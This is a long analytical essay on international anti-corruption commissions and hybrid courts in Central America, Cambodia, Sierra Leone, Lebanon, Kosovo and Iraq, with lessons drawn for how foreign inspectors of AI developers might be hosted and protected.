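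The Pandora affair has since led to a case against Hernández himself, called Pandora II. In August 2026 Alex Navas, a former member of MACCIH, predicted that it would run into the same obstacles as the other cases (Proceso Digital, *Caso contra Juan Orlando Hernández se estancará por pactos de impunidad*, 2026). A week later Gabriela Castellanos, who heads Honduras's National Anti-Corruption Council, thought that prosecutors had already failed in the case (Dubón, *CNA considera que Ministerio Público fracasó en el caso contra Juan Orlando*, 2026).

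### CICIES: a commission that depended on the president

During his campaign, Nayib Bukele promised El Salvador a commission like Guatemala's, and he wanted it in place within his first 100 days as president. In 2019 the OAS signed separate agreements with his office and with the attorney general to create CICIES. The presidency's agreement referred to "active collaboration" in investigating and prosecuting corruption. Reinold cites analysts who found this incompatible both with the attorney general's agreement and with Article 193 of the constitution, which reserves those tasks to the attorney general. None of the agreements included a plan to amend the constitution, so in practice CICIES could only identify suspected offences in the executive, report them to prosecutors and give technical advice.

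CICIES worked with the attorney general, Raúl Melara, to investigate suspicious emergency purchases during the pandemic. Latino Rebels reported that, by June 2021, prosecutors with CICIES's support were investigating at least 12 corruption cases against officials in Bukele's administration. In a Spanish-language statement, WOLA (2021) reported accusations that the government was trying to steer the commission towards opposition politicians alone.

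In May 2021 a newly elected legislature controlled by Bukele's party dismissed Melara and the judges of the constitutional chamber. On 4 June, less than two years after CICIES began, Melara's replacement, Rodolfo Delgado, announced the end of the agreement with the OAS, and Bukele confirmed it (WOLA, *In Leaving Anti-Corruption Accord, Bukele Moves Close to Unchecked Power*, 2021).

Bukele's stated reason was that the OAS had just hired Ernesto Muyshondt as an adviser. Prosecutors were investigating Muyshondt, an opposition politician and former mayor, for conspiracy and electoral fraud. The OAS said in a statement of 8 June that it deeply regretted both Bukele's decision and the reasons for it (OAS (2021)). Hiring Muyshondt was a serious misjudgement by an organisation that was sponsoring an anti-corruption commission. But Almagro had announced the appointment only the day before, and the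 government could have objected to it without closing the commission, so the 12 cases are a likelier explanation.

CICIES formally had the consent of both the presidency and the attorney general, but this gave it little protection because the president's allies could replace the attorney general and so control both offices. In Guatemala, President Morales could not end CICIG's agreement early because Congress had approved it and the Constitutional Court was willing to enforce it. CICIES had no comparable law behind it, and by June 2021 El Salvador no longer had independent constitutional judges who might have protected it.

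An American president could admit AI inspectors by executive agreement much faster than the Senate could approve a treaty. But the inspectors would then depend on the president's goodwill, and their first serious finding against a company close to the president could end their stay.

Ecuador's advisory commission, which rested on a presidential decree, was also short-lived.

### CICIH: four years of talks and no commission

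Xiomara Castro became president of Honduras in January 2022 after promising a UN-backed commission against impunity, CICIH. Her allies in Congress authorised a request for it within days, in Decree 04-2022. The same decree created one of the obstacles to the commission by granting an amnesty to officials who had served under her husband, former president Manuel Zelaya, whom the army deposed in 2009.

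The talks moved slowly at first. Castro wrote to the UN in February 2022, and UN assessors visited in May. *La CICIH en Honduras* (2023), by the Honduran civil society group ASJ, describes what followed as seven months of silence. The two sides signed a memorandum of understanding on 15 December, but it did not establish a commission. The details were to follow in a bilateral agreement, according to the United Nations' *Statement attributable to the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* (2022).

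The UN was much more careful in Honduras than it had been with CICIG, which the Secretary-General had set up without a General Assembly vote. The UN's *Note to Correspondents* lists three conditions: a UN intergovernmental body had to give a mandate, both sides had to confirm in writing that Honduran law offered minimum guarantees, and a bilateral agreement had to enter into force. UN experts visited four times to identify the necessary reforms.

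The General Assembly supplied the mandate in December 2023, but getting the Honduran Congress to act was harder. CESPAD (2024), a Honduran think tank, found that Congress went more than four months without passing anything for the commission. Congress later approved some reforms, but by the time of Human Rights Watch's 2026 report it had changed neither the protection for legislators nor the amnesty. The government and the UN kept extending the memorandum, and the fifth extension came in June 2025. Payes (2025), in *Renovado el Memorándum de Entendimiento sobre la CICIH*, doubted that these renewals amounted to real progress.

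That same month Congress finally passed a special law for CICIH, which would have given it wider powers than CICIG had. La Gaceta's *Decreto No. 48-2025* (2026) would have made the commission a *querellante autónomo*, an autonomous prosecutor, for five years. It could have investigated independently, filed charges and argued cases in every court, alongside the public prosecutor. Guatemala's Constitutional Court had struck down a similar power in 2004, so the Honduran law would probably have faced the same kind of challenge. The attorney general would also have had to accredit each member, and a hostile one could have used this to delay the commission.

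The law was partisan, too. Its preamble blames the governments that followed the 2009 coup, most of them National Party governments, for a "dark stage" of looting and drug trafficking. Castro signed the law on 25 June 2025, but it could take effect only once it was published in the official gazette. It was published on 22 January 2026, days before she handed power to Nasry Asfura of the National Party. When she left office, there was no commission and no bilateral agreement.

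Asfura's government has instead adopted an anti-corruption strategy that creates a presidential transparency commissioner and a plan for international technical assistance, known as PATI. La Gaceta's *Decreto Ejecutivo Número PCM-011-2026* (2026), published in June, sets out the strategy. Foreign experts would work temporarily inside Honduran institutions under separate memoranda with bodies such as the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. They would have no authority of their own, since the decree leaves criminal prosecution exclusively to the public prosecutor. If they disagreed with their hosts on a technical matter, a panel chosen by the president's commissioner would propose a solution.

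In *De la CICIH al PATI*, Irías (2026) concludes that the strategy rules out a new international mission, and reads it as proof that Honduran elites are determined never to have another MACCIH. He concedes that it adopts many of the reforms the UN's experts recommended, including a review of parliamentary immunity and the repeal of Decree 04-2022. The National Party has an obvious interest in ending its rival's amnesty, but repealing the whole decree would also remove the original authorisation to seek a commission. The strategy does not propose repealing the CICIH law, which leaves Honduras with detailed rules for a body that its government has no plans to create.

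In August 2026 Asfura announced that he would send a new anti-corruption law to Congress (Pavón, 2026, *Presidente Nasry Asfura anuncia nueva Ley Anticorrupción y plantea fortalecer controles institucionales*). On 13 August the newspaper La Prensa asked in an editorial, *¿Debe regresar la Maccih?* (2026), whether MACCIH should return.

The UN's conditions partly caused the delay, but they are hard to fault. If the UN had accepted the amnesty and the legislators' protection, much of what its investigators found could not have led to a trial. Its caution spared it another expulsion, but Hondurans gained nothing from the wait.

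### Did weaker powers buy a longer life?

A government might be expected to tolerate a weak commission for longer than a strong one. The Central American record does not support this.

| Body | Partner | Could investigate alone | Role in prosecution | Time at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIG | UN | Yes | Joined cases as complementary prosecutor | 12 years |
| MACCIH | OAS | No | Selected and supervised Honduran prosecutors | 4 years |
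| CICIES | OAS | No | Advised and reported to prosecutors | Under 2 years |
| CICIH, under the 2025 law | UN | Yes | Could have filed its own charges | Never began |

Of the three commissions that operated, the one with the strongest powers lasted longest and the one with the weakest ended soonest. Three cases are far too few to show that strong powers prolong a commission's life, and other differences matter. CICIG started earlier, had several years of firm US support, and threatened few powerful people in its early years. MACCIH and CICIES reached legislators and serving officials much sooner, at a time when the US government cared more about migration.

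Hernández's government was apparently willing to keep MACCIH if the mission gave up UFECIC, so the OAS could have kept it in Honduras for more years by agreeing that it would no longer work on criminal cases. The OAS decided that such a mission was not worth having. A state that hosts AI inspectors could make a similar offer, letting them keep their offices and keep issuing reports but ending their access to the developer's internal records. Inspectors who wanted to keep their posts would be tempted to accept.

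Limited legal powers did not protect MACCIH or CICIES. The people under investigation cared about where the cases were leading, and an indictment by a Honduran prosecutor was as dangerous to them as one by a foreign prosecutor. PATI may well outlast both commissions because its experts will have no cases to bring.

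## Courts with foreign judges: Cambodia, Lebanon and Kosovo

After the OAS mission left Honduras, Honduran judges decided its cases, and most of the well-known ones collapsed. A court with foreign judges is less exposed to this because the foreigners also vote on guilt. But it requires much more of the host, which has to let foreigners help imprison its citizens and sometimes its former leaders. Cambodia, Lebanon and Kosovo got such courts on very different terms. This section compares them with Sierra Leone's court, which finished its work without a serious quarrel with its host.

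| | Cambodia | Sierra Leone | Lebanon | Kosovo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | National law and a UN agreement (2003) | UN treaty (2002) | Unratified agreement that the Security Council brought into force (2007) | EU agreement (2014), constitutional amendment and statute (2015) |
| Seat | Phnom Penh | Freetown, with one trial in the Netherlands | Near The Hague | The Hague |
| Who decides | Cambodian majority that needs at least one foreign vote | Majority appointed by the UN | Foreign majority, Lebanese minority | Foreign judges only |
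| Who pays | Mostly foreign donors | Donors, with UN grants | Lebanon 49%, donors 51% | European Union |
| Host's reaction | Government opposed further cases | Cooperated | Deeply divided | Repeated attempts to curb the court |
| Result | Three people convicted, last judgment in 2022 | Nine convicted, closed in 2013 | Three convicted in their absence, closed in 2023 | Still sitting, main case on appeal |

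### Cambodia: a majority that could not decide alone

The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, and about 1.7 million people died from execution, hunger and overwork. In 1997 the country's two prime ministers asked the UN to help put the surviving leaders on trial. UN experts recommended an international tribunal outside Cambodia because they did not think the country's courts could withstand political pressure. Hun Sen, by then the only prime minister, wanted a Cambodian court with foreign help. In February 2002 Hans Corell, the UN's chief lawyer, broke off the talks because he doubted that the planned court would be independent. The General Assembly told the UN to resume the talks, and the two sides signed an agreement in June 2003.

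The court that resulted, the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia, belonged to the national court system and sat on the outskirts of Phnom Penh. Most of its senior posts had two holders, one Cambodian and one foreign. The two prosecutors worked as equals, and so did the two investigating judges, who gathered the evidence and decided whether a suspect should go to trial. The UN Secretary-General nominated the foreign judges, but Cambodia's judicial council appointed them.

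Cambodian judges outnumbered foreign ones by three to two in the Pre-Trial Chamber and the Trial Chamber, and by four to three in the Supreme Court Chamber, which heard final appeals. To stop the Cambodian judges from deciding alone, the negotiators required a supermajority of four votes out of five, or five out of seven. Even when the Cambodian judges all agreed, they needed one foreign judge's vote, and the foreign judges needed at least two Cambodian votes.

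A rule like this can easily end in deadlock, so the court needed default outcomes for when neither side had the votes. Under the court's rules, the accused was acquitted unless at least four of the five trial judges voted to convict. If the two prosecutors or the two investigating judges disagreed, the agreement sent the dispute to the Pre-Trial Chamber, and the investigation or prosecution continued unless four of the chamber's judges voted to stop it.

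In late 2008 the court's foreign prosecutor, Robert Petit of Canada, wanted to open cases against suspects beyond the five people the court already held. His Cambodian counterpart, Chea Leang, objected that more cases would threaten national stability and strain the court's resources, and that the founders had meant it to try only a few people. In August 2009 the Pre-Trial Chamber's three Cambodian judges voted to stop the new cases, while its two foreign judges voted to let them go on.

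In an ordinary court, a vote of three to two would have ended the investigations. Here a decision needed four votes, so the three Cambodian judges were one short, and under the default rule the investigations continued, as the two foreign judges wanted. The supermajority rule alone would not have produced this result, because the foreign judges had only two of the four votes. If the agreement had said that a deadlocked case lapses, the same votes would have closed the investigations.

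Winning the vote did not guarantee a full investigation. In 2010 Hun Sen told the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, that he would not allow a third case, and his information minister later said that foreigners who wanted more trials should pack their bags. Siegfried Blunk, the German investigating judge, and his Cambodian colleague, You Bunleng, closed the first of the new investigations without questioning the suspects. Blunk resigned in October 2011, saying that ministers' statements could call his independence into doubt. Cambodia's judicial council then declined to appoint the UN's chosen replacement, Laurent Kasper-Ansermet of Switzerland, who left within months.

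Later foreign judges completed the investigations, but the system then failed at the decision on whether to hold a trial. In August 2018 the two investigating judges issued opposite orders about Ao An, a former regional official. The court could try only senior leaders and the people most responsible for the crimes, and You Bunleng dismissed the case because he thought Ao An was neither. Michael Bohlander, the German judge, ordered a trial for genocide and other crimes. They could have sent their disagreement to the Pre-Trial Chamber first, where the default would have applied, but they did not.

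In December 2019 all five judges of the Pre-Trial Chamber agreed that issuing two contradictory orders was unlawful, but they disagreed on the consequence. The three Cambodian judges thought the case should go no further, while the two foreign judges thought the indictment stood and a trial had to follow. The file never reached the Trial Chamber, and in August 2020 the Supreme Court Chamber ended the case because there was no enforceable indictment. The cases against Meas Muth and Yim Tith, where the investigating judges had also issued opposite orders, ended the same way in December 2021.

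The foreign side had the same number of votes and the same argument for going ahead in 2019 as in 2009, but different people had to act next. In 2009 the foreign prosecutor could file the new cases without a Cambodian signature. In 2019 the case could proceed only if the court's administration passed on the file and a chamber with a Cambodian majority opened a trial. A default in favour of going ahead has little effect when the next step depends on the people who voted against doing so.

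A joint inspection team could run into the same difficulty. Suppose international and national inspectors disagree about whether a developer's training run breaks the rules, and the agreement treats an unresolved disagreement as permission to inspect further. That permission would help only if the international inspectors could open the logs without needing a national official to create their accounts.

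### What the Cambodian court cost, and Corell's verdict

By its last judgment in September 2022, the court had worked for sixteen years, spent about $337 million and convicted three people. The first was Kaing Guek Eav, known as Duch, who ran a prison where guards tortured inmates and sent more than 12,000 of them to their deaths. The others were Nuon Chea, the Khmer Rouge's second-in-command, and Khieu Samphan, its head of state. All three received life sentences. Two other leaders received no verdict because Ieng Sary died during the trial and the judges found Ieng Thirith unfit to stand trial.

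The Cambodian court is easy to criticise for costing more than $110 million per convicted person, but that figure leaves out much of what it achieved. More than 200,000 people attended its hearings, most of them Cambodians who could not have travelled to The Hague. Cambodian and foreign judges also voted together for the convictions, including the 2018 finding that the Khmer Rouge committed genocide against the Vietnamese minority, so nobody could dismiss the verdicts as the work of foreigners alone.

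Foreign donors, with Japan the largest, paid the UN's share of the costs. Cambodia was supposed to pay for its own staff but relied on donors for much of that cost too, and in 2013 Cambodian employees went on strike over unpaid wages. A Cambodian director ran the administration with a UN deputy. When Cambodian staff reported that they had to hand over part of their salaries to keep their jobs, the UN had no power to discipline the officials involved.

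Corell, who had negotiated the agreement, later described the Cambodian court as a model not to copy. In his preface to the Open Society Justice Initiative's 2018 handbook, he wrote that the UN should not lend its name to institutions over which it "does not have full administrative control", though he acknowledged that the handbook also found some good innovations in the court.

Corell's rule would have protected the UN's reputation, but three elderly men would probably have died without a trial, because Hun Sen never offered a court that the UN controlled. Whether that would have been better depends on how much the UN's reputation matters in the next negotiation. Reputation may matter more for AI inspection than it did in Cambodia, because if the host appointed most of the inspectors and ran their office, a rival government would have little reason to believe their reports. A host that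 wanted the credibility without the scrutiny would offer an arrangement much like Cambodia's.

Corell also warns in the preface that adding a single official language dramatically raises an institution's costs. The Cambodian court's official languages were Khmer, English and French. Inspectors from several countries would face a milder version of this problem when reading a developer's internal messages, although AI translation has made it much cheaper to solve.

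### Sierra Leone: a treaty court that finished

Corell also led the UN's talks with Sierra Leone, where the design was nearly the reverse. President Ahmad Tejan Kabbah asked for a court in 2000, during the country's civil war. In January 2002, the UN and the government signed a treaty that created the Special Court for Sierra Leone outside the national judiciary. The UN Secretary-General appointed the prosecutor, two of the three judges in each trial chamber and three of the five appeal judges. Decisions needed only a simple majority, so the government-appointed judges could not block a verdict.

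The court sat in the capital, Freetown, among people who had lived through the war. In March 2003 its prosecutor charged Sam Hinga Norman, the serving interior minister, who had led a militia on the government's side and was a hero to many Sierra Leoneans. The police arrested him at his office. The government did not try to close the court in response, as the governments of Guatemala and Honduras did with their commissions. Norman died in 2007 before the judges reached a verdict.

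The Special Court moved only one trial abroad, that of Charles Taylor, the former president of neighbouring Liberia, who had armed the rebels. Officials feared that trying him in Freetown would cause unrest, so the court's own judges tried him in the Netherlands. After they upheld his 50-year sentence in September 2013, the court closed. It had convicted nine people and cost roughly $300 million. A small successor office looks after its prisoners, witnesses and archive.

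Sierra Leone's court is a limited model for other countries. The government had asked for it, most of the defendants had fought against the government, and thousands of UN peacekeepers were in the country when the arrests began. The court also depended heavily on foreign help.

Corell objected to this court's reliance on voluntary contributions. He was "deeply concerned" that UN members did not pay for it through their compulsory dues, and he asked what credibility a national court would have if various donors paid for it instead of the taxpayer. The court did run short, and the General Assembly had to rescue it with grants. But voluntary money kept CICIG's budget out of its host's reach. An inspectorate that relied on AI companies or on one government for its budget would risk the same shortfalls and doubts about its credibility, without the protection CICIG had.

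### Lebanon: consent from the Security Council

On 14 February 2005 a truck bomb in Beirut killed Rafiq Hariri, Lebanon's former prime minister, and 21 other people. Many Lebanese blamed Syria, which then had troops in the country. In December the government asked the UN for a tribunal, and Lebanon and the UN drafted an agreement during 2006. That November, shortly before the cabinet was to approve the draft, ministers from Hezbollah and its ally Amal resigned. The president, Émile Lahoud, who was close to Syria, said that the cabinet no longer had the constitutional authority to act.

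The government signed the agreement in January 2007 anyway, and the UN signed it in February. Parliament still had to ratify it. The government had a majority there, but only the speaker, Amal leader Nabih Berri, could convene a session, and he refused. One officeholder could therefore block the treaty without a vote. In May, Prime Minister Fouad Siniora asked the Security Council to step in.

The Council did so on 30 May in Resolution 1757, with ten votes in favour and five abstentions, including Russia and China. Acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it decided that the agreement's provisions would take effect on 10 June unless Lebanon ratified before then. Lebanon did not ratify, so the tribunal was established without a parliamentary vote, though the agreement had been signed and the prime minister supported it.

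Supporters could say that the Council had only removed a procedural obstacle, because most deputies wanted the tribunal. Opponents replied that Lebanon's constitution gives parliament and the president a role in making treaties, and that the Council had let one side in a domestic dispute bypass those rules. Defence lawyers later argued that the Council had exceeded its powers. The tribunal's judges held that they had no authority to review the Council's decision, so they did not rule on the merits of the objection.

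The Special Tribunal for Lebanon opened in March 2009 in a suburb of The Hague, because judges and witnesses would not have been safe in Beirut. It applied Lebanese criminal law. Foreign judges outnumbered Lebanese judges two to one at trial and three to two on appeal. The chambers decided by simple majority and did not need a supermajority rule, since the Lebanese judges could not outvote the foreign ones.

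The tribunal set off another crisis before it had charged anyone. Hezbollah expected the prosecutor to accuse its members and demanded that the government, now led by Hariri's son Saad, cut ties with the court. Saad Hariri refused, and in January 2011 Hezbollah and its allies brought down his government, days before the prosecutor filed the indictment. Hezbollah denied involvement and said it would never hand over the accused, and the Lebanese police reported that they could not find them.

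The tribunal therefore tried the accused *in absentia*, without them present. Its statute allowed this if the state had not handed the person over or the court had taken all reasonable steps to find them. No international court had done this since Nuremberg. Court-appointed lawyers represented the defendants, and anyone convicted would have a right to a new trial if he later appeared. The prosecution relied mainly on mobile phone network records, which showed that groups of phones had followed Hariri's movements in the weeks before the attack and stopped being used around the time of the explosion.

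In August 2020 the judges convicted Salim Ayyash and acquitted three others. In 2022 the appeal judges overturned two of the acquittals, leaving three men convicted and sentenced to life, none of them in custody. Phone records made the convictions possible, because they came from telephone companies and the prosecutor could use them without the suspects' cooperation. An inspectorate with copies of a developer's logs could likewise reach a finding after the developer stopped answering questions, but it could not act on the finding without the host.

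Under the agreement, Lebanon paid 49% of the costs and other states paid the rest through voluntary contributions. This was meant to give the host a stake in the court, but it also gave Lebanese opponents a yearly chance to attack the court. In 2011 the new prime minister, Najib Mikati, whom Hezbollah had supported, threatened to resign unless Lebanon paid its share of about $32 million. He took the money from a relief fund under his own office so that his cabinet did not have to vote.

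Lebanon's economy collapsed from 2019, and by 2021 the state could no longer pay its share of the tribunal's budget. That June the tribunal cancelled a second trial of Ayyash, over attacks on three other politicians, two weeks before it was due to start. An emergency grant from the UN General Assembly helped the judges complete the appeals in the Hariri case, and the tribunal closed on 31 December 2023. The Security Council's resolution creating the tribunal had allowed other states to cover any shortfall in Lebanon's share but had not required them to, so the Council had no guaranteed way to fund the court it had created.

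The Security Council cannot impose AI inspectors on the United States or China, where inspection matters most, because each has a veto. It could in theory impose them on a smaller country that hosted a large data centre, but the Lebanese record suggests that the inspectors would do most of their work from abroad, with whatever records they could get.

### Kosovo: a national court in another country

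Kosovo's court has the most elaborate legal basis of the four. In 2011 a report by Dick Marty, a Swiss politician, to the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe accused members of the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) of abducting and killing prisoners and trafficking in their organs. The KLA was the guerrilla force that had fought Serbian rule. The European Union set up an investigation, and in 2014 its American head said he had enough evidence to charge some former KLA leaders. Many of these men by then ran the country, and witnesses in earlier trials had changed their stories or died.

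Kosovo consented in three steps. In 2014 its president and the EU's foreign policy chief exchanged letters agreeing to a special court, and the Assembly ratified the exchange as an international agreement. In August 2015 the Assembly added Article 162 to the constitution, which allowed Kosovo to create specialist chambers that could sit abroad. On the same day it passed the statute that governs the court. The Assembly had rejected the amendment in June, but passed it after the United States and the EU warned that the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, might otherwise set up a harsher tribunal.

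The Kosovo Specialist Chambers are attached to every level of the national courts, from the trial court to the Constitutional Court. They apply Kosovo's constitution and international criminal law, but all their judges and prosecutors are foreign, and the EU funds the Chambers. They sit in The Hague under a separate agreement between Kosovo and the Netherlands. Kosovo is legally the host state, but its police cannot enter the building and its politicians cannot replace the judges.

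Two features make the court hard to remove by legal means. First, the government cannot end the court's mandate by waiting. Under Article 162 the mandate had an initial term of five years but continues until the EU notifies Kosovo that the work is finished, whereas CICIG's mandate ended unless both sides renewed it. Second, a special chamber of the Constitutional Court, made up of three foreign judges, decides constitutional questions about the court. In November 2020 the chamber rejected an amendment proposed by President Hashim Thaçi that would have limited the court's mandate.

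Politicians had attacked the court well before that. In December 2017, before it had charged anyone, 43 of the Assembly's 120 deputies demanded an urgent session to repeal its statute. The American ambassador and several European governments condemned the attempt in unusually strong language, and the Assembly's leaders never put it to a vote. In June 2020, when the prosecutor announced charges against Thaçi, he also accused Thaçi and Kadri Veseli, a former speaker of the Assembly, of a secret campaign to overturn the statute. Thaçi denied wrongdoing. He resigned as president that November, when the judges confirmed the indictment, and went to The Hague to face trial.

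Moving the court abroad protected its judges and detainees better than its confidential files or its witnesses, whose families still lived in Kosovo. In September 2020 somebody delivered confidential case files to the KLA war veterans' association in Pristina, whose leaders showed them to journalists and urged the media to publish them. The court later imprisoned two of those leaders for obstruction and intimidation. In the Thaçi trial, the judges reported a persistent climate of witness intimidation, according to Kosovo Specialist Chambers' *Hashim Thaçi and co-defendants found guilty of war crimes* (2026). Some prosecution witnesses recanted, lied or recited lines they had learned.

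AI inspectors could partly copy this arrangement by storing and analysing a developer's records in a third country, where the host's police could not seize them. The developer's employees would still live under the host's law. The host would also give up more than Kosovo did, because a frontier developer's training records, unlike witness statements, have great commercial value.

### The Thaçi verdict and the vote to curb the court

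On 16 September 2026 the trial judges convicted Thaçi, Veseli, Rexhep Selimi and Jakup Krasniqi of war crimes. They found all four criminally responsible for the arbitrary detention of 385 people, the torture of 303 and the murder of 96. The victims were people the KLA saw as opponents, including Serbs, Roma and Kosovo Albanians from rival groups. The vast majority were innocent civilians. The judges acquitted the four of crimes against humanity because the prosecutor had not proved a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Thaçi and Krasniqi received 25 years each, Veseli 18 and Selimi 13.

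The presiding judge stressed that the trial had not been about the legitimacy of the KLA or of its aim of independence. Many people in Kosovo disagreed, and protests broke out. At the time of the verdict, the Assembly had until midnight on 6 October to elect a president, or voters would face their fourth election in less than two years. Prime Minister Albin Kurti needed opposition votes. He got them through a deal in which the Assembly also voted to cut the court's powers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Kosovo rushes war crimes court change to avoid snap poll*.

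The bill passed its first reading on 5 October by 90 votes to none, with protesters outside and the main Serb party, Srpska Lista, absent. European Western Balkans' *Kosovo Assembly adopts amendments to Law on Specialist Chambers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the court try only organ trafficking and crimes directly linked to it, committed between 1 July 1999 and 31 December 2000. Within 30 days of the law taking effect, jurisdiction would be reviewed in every existing case, whatever its stage. Charges outside the new limits could go to Kosovo's own courts, together with the evidence and the prosecution's files. Sentences could not exceed 15 years, prisoners would serve them in Kosovo, and the president could pardon them.

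The bill did not mention Thaçi, but it fitted his case closely. The charges against the four men covered March 1998 to September 1999, so most of the alleged crimes came before the new starting date, and none of the charges concerned organ trafficking. The sentencing cap would have shortened every sentence except Selimi's. If a trial judgment could still be appealed, the relevant parts could be overturned and the proceedings dropped or transferred. The transfer of files may have been the most dangerous provision, because it would have sent witnesses' statements back to the country where they were afraid.

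The final vote took place minutes before the midnight deadline, and the Assembly then elected Justina Shiroka Pula as president. Under the constitution, ten deputies or the ombudsman could challenge the law in the Constitutional Court within eight days, according to Bislimi's *Zakon o Specijalnom sudu na Kosovu*.

The EU expressed "deep concern" on 7 October and said that the changes violated Kosovo's international obligations to it, as Tuhina reported in *EU Says Kosovo's Changes To War Crimes Court Law Violate International Obligations*. The Assembly may change its own statutes, but doing so does not automatically change the international agreement that Kosovo had earlier consented to and on which the court's statute rests, as Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Može li Kosovo promijeniti međunarodni sporazum o Specijalnom sudu samo putem zakona?* explains. A new statute could therefore put Kosovo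 in breach of its agreement with the EU without releasing Kosovo from it.

The opposition Democratic Party of Kosovo (PDK), which Thaçi once led, then asked the new president to send the law back to the Assembly, even though the party had proposed it. She did so on 22 October. Sadiku wrote in *Çfarë ndodh tani me Ligjin për Specialen pasi presidentja e riktheu* that the Assembly had passed the law in haste and under pressure. On 23 October the EU welcomed the president's decision and told deputies that they had no right to change the law without the EU's prior consent, according to DTT-NET's *EU tells Kosovo lawmakers they cannot change special war crimes court law* (2026). Deputies received the formal decision on 26 October, Xhemajliu reported in *Ligji për Specialen, Presidentja ua dërgon deputetëve dhe kryeparlamentares vendimin për kthimin* (2026).

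The law is still not in force. The Assembly's speaker, Albulena Haxhiu, said in an interview covered in Albeu.com's *Haxhiu* (2026) on 6 December that deputies can no longer change the text, but can pass it again with at least 61 votes or let the president's veto stand. She admitted having reservations about the law's drafting, and said the governing party, Vetëvendosje, had supported it knowing that other institutions might return it. Deputies could therefore satisfy the protesters and leave other institutions to stop the law.

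Haxhiu still called the court's decision an injustice, but she warned against acting for appearances in ways that could make matters worse, and reminded the public that the special constitutional chamber exists. A government working group led by Glauk Konjufca, with members from every parliamentary group, is drafting a state strategy. OBCT's *Kosovo launches new initiative to amend law on Specialist Chambers* reports that Kosovo also began work in November on a new bill to amend that law, despite international opposition. A more careful text might be harder for the EU to resist.

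Meanwhile the criminal case has moved to appeal. The court's president, Ekaterina Trendafilova, has appointed the appeal judges, according to GazetaBlic's *Thaçi, Veseli e Krasniqi e njoftuan Gjykatën Speciale të premten* (2026). According to Xhemajliu's *Krerët e UÇK-së dërgojnë njoftimin për Apel* (2026), Thaçi, Veseli and Krasniqi gave notice of their appeals on 27 November and Selimi on 30 November, and the prosecution also plans to appeal. If deputies pass the October text again, the provision on unfinished appeals could still apply to the convictions.

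Kosovo's layered consent has held so far, while El Salvador's, which rested on agreements with two offices, collapsed in a day. The constitutional layer is the hardest to remove. Ninety deputies are more than two-thirds of the Assembly, but a constitutional amendment also needs two-thirds of the deputies who hold seats reserved for minorities, so the Serb deputies who stayed away in October could probably block one. Kosovo's political position has also helped. It wants to join the EU and depends on Western governments for its security, so its leaders have reason to listen when the EU objects.

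Inspectors would have weaker legal protection in the United States, where foreign objections also carry less weight. A constitutional amendment to protect them is very unlikely, and a treaty would give them less security than Article 162 gives the court in The Hague, because American courts follow a later act of Congress over an earlier treaty. The treaty would still bind the United States towards other countries, as the exchange of letters still binds Kosovo towards the EU, but the inspectors could lose their access to the company the day the new act took effect.

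## Iraq: the United Nations team that collected evidence and was asked to leave

UNITAD, a United Nations team, gathered evidence in Iraq about the crimes of Islamic State, the extremist group that seized much of the country's north and west in 2014. Iraq demanded everything the team had gathered, three years before Kosovo's Assembly voted for a law that could have brought prosecution files to Kosovo. UNITAD closed in September 2024 at Iraq's request. Iraq received part of the archive, and a complete copy went to New York, where prosecutors and victims' lawyers have struggled to use it.

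### A team that Iraq invited reluctantly

By 2015 the Yazidis, a religious minority whom Islamic State killed and enslaved, were asking for an international trial. Iraq had not joined the International Criminal Court, and the court's prosecutor declined to pursue the foreign fighters the court could have charged, because few of them were leaders. In September 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, proposed a team that would investigate but not prosecute. *Reflecting on UNITAD's Legacy* (2025), by the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre, a human rights group, says that Iraq's government thought it could handle terrorism cases itself and disliked the implication that it needed foreigners. The government asked for help in August 2017, after a year of diplomatic pressure.

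The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2379* created the team, UNITAD, in September 2017. UNITAD could collect, preserve and store evidence of war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide, but it could not charge or try anyone. Its evidence was meant for "fair and independent criminal proceedings" in national courts, and the Iraqi authorities were to be the main recipient. Both conditions could be met only if Iraqi trials were fair by the UN's standards.

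The resolution allowed 60 days to draft terms of reference acceptable to Iraq, but the talks took more than four months. The main dispute was whether Iraq could use the team's evidence in trials that might end in a death sentence. The final text left the question open, according to Just Security's *UN Releases Guidelines for Team Investigating ISIS Crimes in Iraq*. The terms, annexed to the UN Secretary-General's *Letter dated 9 February 2018* (2018), never mention the death penalty. They require the team to share evidence in line with "United Nations policies and best practice", and UN policy is not to share evidence for trials in which a court could impose a death sentence. Iraq knew about this policy because UN officials had raised it during the talks. The wording let Iraq sign a text that didn't mention the death penalty, while the UN could still enforce its policy later.

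In other respects the terms were generous. Iraq promised the team freedom of movement, access to all places and sources of information, and protection for witnesses. The Secretary-General appointed the team's head, the Special Adviser, after consulting Iraq. The Special Adviser appointed everyone else, including Iraqi investigative judges and prosecutors, who were to work "on an equal footing" with the foreign experts. None of them could take instructions from a government.

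UNITAD was also better protected than CICIG, because it was part of the UN. Its money came from member states' compulsory dues, supplemented by voluntary contributions. A 1946 convention gave its staff the UN's immunities and made any document it held inviolable. But its mandate still depended on Iraq, because after the first two years the Council would extend the team's work there only if Iraq asked. From 2019, Iraq asked for one year at a time.

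### From collection to courtroom

Much of the evidence came from Iraq's own courts, and the team benefited from Islamic State's habit of keeping administrative records. The team and the Iraqi authorities digitised about 15 million pages and copied data from hundreds of seized phones and hard drives. Other material came from witnesses, foreign governments, human rights groups and the internet. The physical items the team received, such as paper files and discs, were usually copies.

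Interviewers had to obtain a witness's consent before taking a statement. They explained how the team would store the statement and who might use it, then recorded the witness's answer in writing or on tape. A witness could agree to share the statement with some courts but not others, withhold identifying details, or ask the team to seek consent again each time somebody requested it.

In *Road map for completion of the mandate* (2024), Christian Ritscher, the German prosecutor who was then Special Adviser, describes how his staff handled evidence. They logged each item in a database that recorded its chain of custody, meaning who had held it and when, so that a court could check for tampering. They then processed the file and uploaded it to a search platform, where analysts could compare it with others. They kept physical items in secure storage in Baghdad and Erbil.

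When a prosecutor asked for evidence, the team applied four tests, which Ritscher set out in an annex to the UN Secretary-General's *Implementation of resolution 2697* (2024). The authority had to have jurisdiction over the crime. Whoever had supplied the evidence had to consent. The trial had to be fair, which the team judged against twelve rights, including the right to a lawyer, the right to appeal and protection from forced confessions. Finally, the court had to be barred from imposing the death penalty.

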